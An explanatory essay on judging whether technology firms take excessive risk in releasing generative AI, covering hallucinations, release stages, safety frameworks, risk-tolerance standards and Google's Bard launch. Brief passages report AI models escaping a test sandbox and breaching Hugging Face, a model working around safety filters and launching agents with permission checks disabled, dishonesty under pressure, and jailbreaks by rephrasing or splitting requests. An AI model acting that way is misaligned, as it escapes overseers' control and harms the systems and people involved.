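# Are large technology firms taking too much risk with generative AI, and how can one judge?

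## How generative AI products are released and why the question arose

Generative AI is software that, after training on large amounts of data, produces text, images, sound, video or actions on request. Most people first encountered it in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic now offer similar products, and all of these firms know when they release them that they will sometimes fail. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that users should not "blindly trust" the tools' output, as Tubefilter (2025) reported. Critics think the firms impose dangers on people who never agreed to them. Defenders reply that nobody can find every fault in advance, and that people can't benefit from a useful product until it is released. Both views depend on facts about how the technology fails and how firms decide to release it.

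### How the failures differ from ordinary bugs

Programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions. If a program miscalculates a tax bill, the same input usually reproduces the mistake, and someone can find the faulty line and correct it. Developers of generative AI instead use deep learning, which passes examples through layers of simple connected units and adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the output is wrong. The finished model is, in effect, an enormous file of weights, and no line in it contains the rule behind a bad answer. Engineers can train the model further or add a filter, then measure whether the bad answer has become rarer.

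A problem may still turn up because even identical requests can get different answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

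The field calls such inventions hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues explain mathematically why they are hard to remove. In the first stage of training, a model learns which strings of words are likely. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For each person one date is right and 364 are wrong, and all look equally plausible unless the right one appeared in the data. A model that fits its data well will therefore make errors even if the data contain none. For facts like these, the error rate is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data (statisticians use that share to estimate how much they have not seen). If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of them wrong.

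That bound applies to the raw model. A second stage of training follows, often to reduce hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate models for the hallucinations that persist after it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who optimise for test scores get models that guess. A model that always said "I don't know" would never invent a date, but it would be useless, so to some extent the developer chooses the failure rate. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains from factual questions less often than its predecessor and gives both more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

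Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be afterwards, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Tests measure failure rates only for the uses that testers thought to try, and people use chatbots for almost anything. OpenAI acknowledged this limit for its own model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Some of the gap is avoidable, though. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people might misuse their systems. Organisations should make such lists even though no list would be complete.

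The most familiar failure of generative AI is inventing facts. Harmful advice is worse for the person who follows it. For example, a chatbot may respond to someone with an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts in a way that increases the danger, and Anthropic tests for each of these risks separately. People also deliberately use these products to harm others, through fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent. Models refuse many such requests, but users can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into smaller steps.

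AI agents add the risk of unwanted actions. An agent is a model that developers connect to tools, such as a web browser, and set to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, so it can do damage before anyone checks its work. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were still in testing, according to the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

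### From training to general release

Training has two main stages. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad base of information. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, and teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. They then build a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful output or action less likely, and it can be built into the model or added outside it.

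Staff often use a model before the public does. This internal deployment also serves as a trial, though outsiders know little about it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company made internal use of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, conditional on an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitored the model's work from then on. Anthropic monitored its own internal deployment of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters and, more rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks turned off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. They are an example of a known failure, which is a kind of fault that the firm had evidence of before release, whether or not it knew how often the fault would occur.

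Formal safety tests measure a model's dangerous capabilities, examine its behavior, and have attackers try to get past its safeguards. Many firms tie these tests to a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the firm tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A framework can delay a release. OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's framework that is a "Critical" capability, and *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, states that this rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, then released the model. It set the threshold, judged the evidence and made the decision itself.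 At Anthropic, too, staff ran most of the evaluations, although outside groups such as the evaluator METR contributed some.

The results go into a system card, the report that a firm publishes with a model to describe its tests, known failures and safeguards. These cards can be long and frank. In its card for Mythos 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages, Anthropic admits that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". But Ziosi and colleagues describe adoption of such documents as uneven, and a firm can change a card after releasing the product. On September 9, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its discussion in the Astra card of what its alignment tests could not establish.

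In a staged release, the firm gives the model to a small or vetted group first and to more people if the results are acceptable. OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations, promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", and reserved its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. This was meant to give businesses time to fix weaknesses in their own systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened the rollout to an earlier restricted release by Anthropic, which began in April 2026, when partners including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco tested Claude Mythos privately. ITPro reported that in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with an automatic switch to an older model whenever a request looked high-risk. By September the company was offering a single set of weights under two names: Fable 5.1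 for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in some fields, for vetted users. Whether a model is safe to release therefore depends on who gets it and with which safeguards.

After general release, developers keep updating the product. They collect complaints, watch for new problems, and retrain and adjust the model. The stages of release are less distinct for agents, because their behavior in varied real settings is hard to predict from earlier tests alone, according to a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Some testing of agents therefore happens in public, whatever the firm calls the stage.

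Updates also depend on the firm still controlling the model. A hosted model runs on the firm's own computers, so the firm can monitor requests, tighten a filter or withdraw the product. With open weights, anyone can download the model files and run them. The firm can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the old one or control who uses it. Users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model without being monitored. Open weights also bring large benefits to researchers and to smaller companies that could not afford to develop a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

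### Which firms count as large, and what size adds

Google, Microsoft and Meta are large by any measure; Fortune (2026) put Google's value at $3.9 trillion in February. Calling OpenAI and Anthropic large needs a little more justification. In January 2023 a New York Times report, republished in the Khaleej Times, described OpenAI as a small company. Less than three years later, OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users and predicted nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT for the year, according to *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Anthropic has no search engine or social network, but some of the world's biggest technology companies test and use its models, and its Mythos model was capable enough to attract regulators' scrutiny and a Pentagon ban. A bad release by either firm can now reach a vast public or important computer systems, which matters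 more for questions of risk than the firm's age.

The older firms still have an audience already using their other products, which the newer firms mostly lack. People who open ChatGPT have chosen to use a chatbot, but people who use a search engine may find an AI-written answer above the links without having made that choice. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 on the first day across much of an ecosystem with billions of users, including Search. The Gemini chatbot had 650 million monthly users the month before. Not all of those billions encountered the new model at once, but the gap between the two figures roughly indicates how many people Google can reach who never sought out a chatbot.

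Search volume also affects the risk. Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, put Google's traffic at 10 million searches a minute while interviewing its co-founder Sergey Brin for Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). If an AI answer accompanied every search and one in a million were dangerously wrong, Google would give ten dangerous answers a minute, or 14,400 a day. Pichai's advice to learn what the tools are good at is also of little use to people who don't realise they are using one.

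### Google's restraint in 2022 and its change of course

Google had most of this reach in 2022 but chose not to use it for chatbots. It had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021, with warnings about misuse and about biased or misleading output, but few people outside the company could try it. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that Google did not want to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls", at least not yet. Four weeks later OpenAI made ChatGPT free to anyone with an internet connection, as O'Brien (2023) recounted in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*.

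Google employees asked at a staff meeting that December whether the company was losing its edge. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, answered that releasing such models too quickly could damage Google's reputation and that smaller startups had less to lose, according to Gizmodo, citing CNBC. Reputation is an imperfect stand-in for safety, because a firm protecting its brand may hold back a product that is embarrassing but harmless, yet release one that causes harm nobody traces to the firm.

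The policy was already changing that month. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Pichai had decided within nine days to prepare a set of AI products immediately, and Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to abandon "their customary caution".

The public learned of the change in January 2023 from a report carried by the Khaleej Times. New York Times reporters had reviewed a slide presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. The accompanying measures show that this meant taking more risk. Google had set up a "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who check for fairness and ethics to approve products faster. It would also find ways for product teams to conduct their own reviews, and it intended to unveil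 more than 20 new products that year. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for a chatbot in search, but the bar was lower for other products, where Google would try to curb hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks, all of which can lead to lawsuits against a company.

Nothing in that reporting suggests that LaMDA had become safer between November and January. The critics' case, in its simplest form, is that Google became willing to take more risk after a rival released a product. A more charitable reading is that Google also learned something from ChatGPT's reception about which faults the public would tolerate, because millions of people had tried a chatbot with obvious faults.

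Google's leaders disagree about whether the earlier restraint was right. Pichai has defended it, saying in remarks quoted by NDTV that the chatbot had many issues and that there was "a lot of risk putting it out at that point". According to PPC Land, he has also described the internal version of LaMDA as "a lot more toxic" than the one Google showed the public in 2022. Brin, speaking at Stanford in December 2025, counted the hesitation among the company's mistakes, saying Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Both men agree that the chatbot was faulty and that Google knew it. They were speaking after Google had caught up, which makes either judgement easier to offer.

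## Choosing what to judge and the standard of excessive risk

Two people can agree on the facts about a release, as Pichai and Brin largely did about LaMDA, and still disagree about whether it was too risky. One may be judging a single product and the other a company's whole strategy. They may be comparing the release with different alternatives. Or they may hold different standards of how much risk is too much, in which case more evidence may not resolve the disagreement.

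### One release or the whole industry

A complaint about "Google's AI" could concern a single release, a product through all its versions, the company's record over several years, or the pace of the entire industry, and the verdict can differ for each. If 20 of the products Google planned for 2023 each had an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, a reviewer might reasonably approve every one, yet the chance that at least one would cause serious harm would be about 18%. Somebody therefore has to judge the programme as well as the products, which staff don't do when they review one launch at a time.

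It is harder to hold any one firm responsible for the pace of the industry. ChatGPT's release led Google to speed up, so some of the risk from OpenAI's decision came from products OpenAI did not make. A complaint about pace can therefore be right even if every release was defensible. Such a complaint is weak evidence against any particular product, and its natural remedy is a rule for all firms.

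Whether a release is too risky also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 5% of medical questions. If people previously relied on web searches that misled them 8% of the time, the release makes them safer. But if the firm could have cut the rate to 2% by waiting three months, a later release would have been better. If most of the dangerous answers concern drug doses, a narrower release that refuses those questions may be better than either. A rival chatbot with a 6% rate would make this one look good without making it any safer. Comparing the release only with no release ignores the later or narrower releases that most critics want. The fairest comparison is usually with the best option the firm had at the time.

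Developers often report marginal risk, the risk a release adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that firms choose very different baselines, including human performance, the world before the release, the firm's own previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That works if the state of the art doesn't change. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, although each increase looks small.

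Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI may adjust the requirements in its safety framework if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A sensible argument for this is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, withholding it prevents less harm and still denies users the benefits. But a second product can reach new users and have faults of its own, and every firm can use another firm's release to justify its own. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

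### Four standards

One standard is positive expected net benefit. To apply it, an assessor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The release passes if the total is above zero or, on a stricter version, if no alternative has a higher total. The main attraction of this standard is that it gives equal weight to people harmed by a delay and people harmed by the release. The main objection is that the total can be large even when a small group of people die for the convenience of millions. The values and probabilities are also often unknown. Ziosi and colleagues call cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and say that it is hard to apply to harms nobody can quantify.

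A fixed limit protects the small group. The best-known example comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, with these figures as guidelines:

| Estimated risk | HSE's position |
|---|---|
| Worker's risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year | Unacceptable, except for fairly exceptional groups |
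| Risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, imposed on a member of the public | Unacceptable |
| Risk of death between those limits and 1 in a million a year | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Risk of death below 1 in a million a year | Broadly acceptable |
| Chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of a single industrial accident killing 50 or more people | Intolerable |

In the middle region, an operator already under the limit must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduces this to two questions for operators of major chemical sites: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested ceiling of ten times the benefit. Near the limit, an operator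 might therefore have to spend as much as £16.5 million for each death it could expect to prevent. An AI firm that has left a cheap filter switched off would struggle to answer the second question, however low its failure rate.

HSE based the 50-death criterion on a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risks Parliament discussed and ministers judged "just tolerable" after improvements. It did not derive any of its limits from a formula. HSE also says that the individual limits "rarely bite", partly because public concern usually decides the matter first and partly because they were set leniently to accommodate the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, for example, construction workers in Britain had a yearly risk of death of 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. HSE calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid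 benchmarks. The safety engineers Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how industry uses such targets.

The figures fit generative AI badly because so many people are exposed. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 across the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed in 2025 would mean 80,000 deaths a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level would mean 800. HSE recognises that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total, which is one reason it has a separate criterion for large accidents. But that criterion applies to single events at industrial sites. If 800 people died in a year after following a chatbot's advice, they would die separately, and no single event would come near 50 deaths. A fixed limit for AI would also need to cap total deaths per year.

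HSE itself reports another objection to fixed limits, which is that they can push regulators towards unrealistic worst-case scenarios. A precautionary rule deliberately accepts some of that danger. Where harm may be grave and irreversible, it requires the firm to hold back until it has good evidence of safety, even if nobody can estimate the probability of disaster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for treating AI this way. Older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, but an AI-enabled biological weapon might do global damage the first time. Waiting also has option value, meaning that it keeps a choice open until more is known.

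With enough imagination, one can link almost any product to a catastrophe, and no test can rule out every path. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example to a patient who dies before a useful medical tool arrives. A workable precautionary rule therefore needs a threshold of plausibility, such as a specific route to disaster with some evidence for each step. Ziosi and colleagues mention a less absolute method, robust decision making, which climate and disaster planners use. They test each option against many possible futures and measure success in several ways, so they don't have to rely on one forecast. The method's suitability for advanced AI is largely untested.

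Someone who distrusts all these estimates can instead hold a firm to its own published risk acceptance criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for how much risk is tolerable. If the firm then releases a model that fails the criterion, critics can fault it without first winning an argument about ethics. According to Stelling and colleagues, California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework. But the firm writes the rule and can rewrite it, and the fines give it a reason to be vague. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies, and all scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. A firm's compliance therefore proves little until someone has examined the rule itself, though a violation still counts against the firm. Courts apply different tests for negligence and defective products.

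### xAI's limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2

Most AI developers base their thresholds on what a model can do, which is only an indirect measure of the likelihood and severity of harm. xAI (2025), the company that makes the chatbot Grok, went further in August 2025 by publishing two numerical criteria for release. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI described the tests but did not explain why it chose these numbers over, say, 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

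Whether a limit of 1 in 20 is strict enough depends on how many attempts a person can make and what the answers contain. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who kept rephrasing a forbidden question would need 20 attempts on average to get an answer, and someone who needed ten different answers would need about 200. The limit might be strict enough if xAI reliably banned people after five forbidden requests, but it would only slow them down if they could open new accounts all day. The answers that get through might be textbook chemistry or the one step an attacker was missing.

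A proper justification for the 1 in 20 figure would start from a tolerable chance of an attack and work backwards. It would need estimates of how many people try, how many attempts they get, and how much an answer helps them beyond what they could find elsewhere. Without those estimates, the figure measures how strict the refusals are but is of little use in judging the danger.

The rate also depends on how hard the testers try to get around the model's refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April while the limits still applied, reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. xAI tested the underlying model with single-turn jailbreak templates, which are ready-made messages for getting around refusals. These templates don't test whether an attacker could succeed by spreading the request over a whole conversation.

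The limit of 1 in 2 is harder to defend. A model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass. xAI used the test as an indicator of "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, but it did not explain how a dishonesty rate translates into that danger. One could argue that current training methods could do little better than 1 in 2. HSE would call that a technology-based criterion, which shows what is feasible but not that the result is safe enough.

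xAI also seems to have made an exception. It wrote that the MASK results for its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns at the time, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the criterion contained no exception for coding models, and calls the limits "near-meaningless". The excuse is not absurd, since a coding tool has fewer occasions to mislead the public. But if a firm can add an exception after seeing a result, fixing the criterion in advance achieves little.

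The framework that xAI (2025) issued that December kept both numbers, but the version that took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026) dropped them. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, add a safety margin, and release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". This is an improvement in one way, because other industries define risk by probability and severity. But outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a fixed number such as 1 in 20. Google has moved towards similar language. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), says that its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

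California law defines a catastrophic risk partly by size: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and sets no tolerable frequency. HSE's criterion for large accidents uses a similar number of deaths but also limits how often such an accident may be expected.

A product can also meet criteria like xAI's and still be dangerous in ways they don't cover. In January 2026, while both of xAI's limits were in force, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age verification and failing content moderation. Neither limit concerned children. xAI's criteria also applied to a model's answers on two tests, while Common Sense Media tried the mobile app, the website and Grok's account on the social network X.

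Ziosi and colleagues list three open problems in deciding how much risk is acceptable: tying acceptance criteria to actual harms, keeping risks comparable when firms use different baselines, and choosing a decision method when uncertainty is high. They add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, because a model's test performance does not reveal them. Some researchers want members of the public to help set the criteria, for instance through panels.

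### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

Public involvement matters because people care how they came to bear a risk as well as how large it is. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared activities by their deaths per person-hour of exposure and their average yearly benefit per person. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* summarises his conclusion that the public will accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. A skier may accept a danger on the slopes that they would never accept from a chemical plant next door.

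Starr inferred what risks people find acceptable from what they had put up with, which is shaky because they may not have known the risk or may have had no power to refuse it. When asked directly, people often say that existing risks are too high, and they are less willing to accept hazards that they dread or can't control. So one should not multiply an AI limit by 1,000 just because users have clicked "I agree". HSE's limits allow workers only ten times the risk that others may impose on the public. There is much better evidence that limits should be higher for voluntary risks than there is for how much higher they should be.

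People consent to the risks of generative AI to different degrees. Few people who choose a chatbot know its failure rate, and search users who are shown AI answers may not have chosen to use AI. The target of an AI-written fraud or a fake sexual image never agreed to anything and gets no benefit from the product. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the decision or the sale. A warning can make a user's consent better informed but doesn't protect the fraud victim, so it makes sense to set a stricter limit for harm to people who don't use the product.

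A low average risk can also hide a greater risk to some people. HSE put the average risk of death from domestic gas at 1 in 1,510,000 a year, which is below its "broadly acceptable" level. It still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. For a chatbot, the people at greater risk might be users with an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts, and a low failure rate across all conversations is weak evidence that the rate is low in theirs.

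### What the polls show

In a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. A February survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, had a similar result, with 63% choosing "too quickly", 2% "too slowly", and 16% not sure.

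Negative views of AI outnumber positive ones however a survey words the question, though the wording changes the size of the gap. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random. In a Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. In a Quinnipiac University survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm.

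"Too fast" doesn't measure risk, because people may give that answer for reasons as different as jobs, privacy and human extinction. The question also leaves out which product is being judged, what the alternative is, and how likely or bad the harm would be. Roser reports that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That result is more alarming, but it doesn't give an estimate of the probability either, since a person can be, and arguably should be, very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction.

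The polls are better evidence about consent. When most of the public says the pace is too fast, firms can't assume that the public has accepted the risks of that pace, and the case for outside limits becomes stronger. Roughly one in four US adults uses a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but using a chatbot shows only that people find it worthwhile now that it exists, not that they consent to the risks. They may still want firms to slow down, just as someone can drive to work every day and want lower speed limits.

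### An invented release under each standard

Suppose a firm wants to release a free health assistant and expects 20 million users. It estimates that the assistant will prevent 300 deaths a year by persuading people to see a doctor in time, and will cause 100 by giving wrong advice about medicines. All 100 deaths would occur among the 200,000 users who take blood thinners.

The assistant passes the net-benefit test because releasing it results in 200 fewer deaths a year than not releasing it. The average risk to a user is 1 in 200,000, within HSE's tolerable region. But a user on blood thinners has a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public, so the release fails a fixed limit on individual risk. It passes the firm's own criteria if they have no threshold for medical advice, as xAI's did not in 2025. A precautionary rule aimed at catastrophe would probably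 not block a hosted version, because the firm could withdraw it before the deaths multiplied, but the case for releasing open weights would be weaker.

Suppose the firm can make the assistant refuse all questions about doses. This narrower release would prevent 280 deaths and cause 5. The net gain rises to 275, and the risk to users on blood thinners falls to 1 in 40,000. The narrower release is better than the full one by both standards. The firm would still have to look for reasonably practicable ways to prevent the remaining five deaths.

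The conflict returns if the refusals don't work and the only alternative is to wait six months for a better model. In those six months the full release would prevent 150 deaths and cause 50. The firm should release now if the standard is net benefit, because waiting would mean a net 100 more deaths. Under the fixed limit it should wait, because 200,000 people would face a risk well above what HSE would let anyone impose on them. If the estimates are already right, more testing can't resolve this, and one has to decide whether saving a larger number of people justifies exposing a smaller group to that much risk. Consent could change the answer, because HSE wrote its public limit for risks that others impose. The limit would have less force if the firm told those patients about the danger and they chose to use the assistant anyway.

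## Finding out what a firm knew before release

The maker of the hypothetical health assistant expected 100 deaths and knew they would all be among people who take blood thinners. Real firms seldom publish such figures, so a critic must work out from documents and witnesses what a firm knew at release. Saying that a firm "knew" can mean several things, some of which count much more against it than others.

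### What "they knew" can mean

A firm may know only that a type of failure exists. Every firm that sells a chatbot, for example, knows that chatbots invent facts. Such knowledge is weak evidence of recklessness, because every product ships with faults, and carmakers likewise know that brakes sometimes fail. If knowing this were enough to make a release reckless, every release would be reckless, and the word would not distinguish one firm from its competitors.

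Knowing how often a failure occurs is more useful than knowing only that it exists. With a rate, a firm can estimate the total harm, compare the product with what people use now, and decide whether another month of work is worthwhile. A firm that finds its product gives dangerous answers to 5% of medical questions faces a different decision from one that finds a rate of 0.01%.

Knowledge that a failure will hit a particular group matters most, because a firm that knows who is in danger can no longer rely on a low average failure rate. It can also often protect those people with a small change, such as blocking one topic or one age group. This knowledge counts only when the firm has evidence that the failure is more frequent or more severe for that group, since any product with hundreds of millions of users will have children and people in crisis among them.

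Catastrophes are an exception to this ranking, because under a precautionary rule a plausible route to one is reason enough to hold back.

### Where the evidence comes from

A system card is the easiest place to start, because it is a dated statement in the firm's own words. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models, so it could not later claim that it didn't know. But the firm chooses what goes into the card, and it may never have tested for a fault that the card doesn't mention. Some results may also describe a version of the model that the public never used. For example, OpenAI gives outside testers early versions of its models and versions with fewer safeguards, so that they can find out what the underlying model can do. Cards can also make candid firms look worse, since 200 pages of test results contain more unflattering findings than a two-page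 summary.

After a public failure, a firm may publish a post-mortem. Because it has the logs, it can often identify a cause that outsiders could not. But it also has a reason to present the failure as rare and unforeseeable, and it chooses which statistics to publish.

Court discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, can produce messages that a firm would never have published. Because these messages have names and dates, they are the best evidence of who knew what, and when. However, the opposing lawyers choose which passages to quote, and the messages may emerge years after the release. Leaked documents are also selective. A leaked rule proves what the firm permitted but is poor evidence of how often the product did it.

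Staff can fill in what documents leave out, such as who heard a warning and how a manager replied. But the people who talk to reporters are often unhappy, and few of them see the whole company. Their complaint may also be too general to settle what the firm knew about one product. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) quotes a New York Times article on a group, including nine current and former OpenAI employees, that in June 2024 described "a culture of recklessness and secrecy" at the company. They could be right about the culture even if OpenAI knew of no particular fault.

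Outside researchers' published warnings are useful evidence because nobody can rewrite them afterwards. Such a warning shows that someone could foresee the problem, but not that anyone senior at the firm read it or that it stood out from other warnings that came to nothing.

A chatbot's own statements prove nothing about what its maker knew. In January 2026 xAI's Grok produced an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, which included a date and admitted "a failure in safeguards". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write the text and that xAI itself had posted nothing.

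### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After an accident, people see a warning that was one message among hundreds as the one that everyone ignored.

Suppose a firm launches 100 products and its staff object seriously to 60 of them. Three of those 60 cause grave harm, and none of the other 40 do. A reporter who investigates the three failures will find an ignored warning every time. But a manager who received one of those objections before a launch faced a 5% chance of grave harm. The objections were worth taking seriously, even though 57 of the 60 products caused no grave harm.

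One can guard against hindsight bias by drawing up a timeline that ends at the release date and asking what a careful person would have concluded from it. The more specifically a warning identified the cause of the harm and its victims, the less likely it is to seem important only in hindsight. It also helps to ask whether one would criticise the same decision if nothing had gone wrong, since a firm that releases a dangerous product takes the same risk whether or not harm follows.

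Firms can also abuse the idea by calling every failure unforeseeable. To judge that claim, one can ask whether an ordinary test would have found the fault.

### Google's Bard and AI Overviews

Google's employees found serious faults in Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, before its release. According to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), one tester called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba-diving advice would probably result in serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.

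The warnings also reached managers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

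Google released Bard that month and called it an experiment. Employees said that leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of anything with that label. According to *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), the head of Bard had also told staff that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Bloomberg's April article names nobody who was hurt. Google kept Bard running and said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some of its staff thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

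Google therefore knew about this type of failure and had rough evidence that it was common for certain questions. The evidence about how many people would ask those questions is weaker. Few people would consult a chatbot while landing a plane, but many plan dives and could ask about them. Bloomberg's sources are 18 current and former workers at Google, which had recently cut about 12,000 jobs. Their most damaging evidence may be an account of a December 2022 meeting where Gennai suggested that a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch, although child safety still required 100%. If that account is right, Google had already decided to accept more faults of some kinds when the testers found them.

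In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results, to everyone in the United States. According to Google's post-mortem, *AI Overviews*, the company had already run adversarial tests, tried samples of typical queries and switched the feature on for a share of real searches. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* reports that the feature had accuracy problems throughout months of public testing. Within days of the launch, users were sharing an answer that drew on a satirical article about eating rocks, and another that suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

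Google replied that almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, so the only pages on the subject were jokes. It also said many screenshots were fakes, including some that showed dangerous answers about depression and smoking while pregnant. Anyone who judged the release from social media would have counted harms that never happened.

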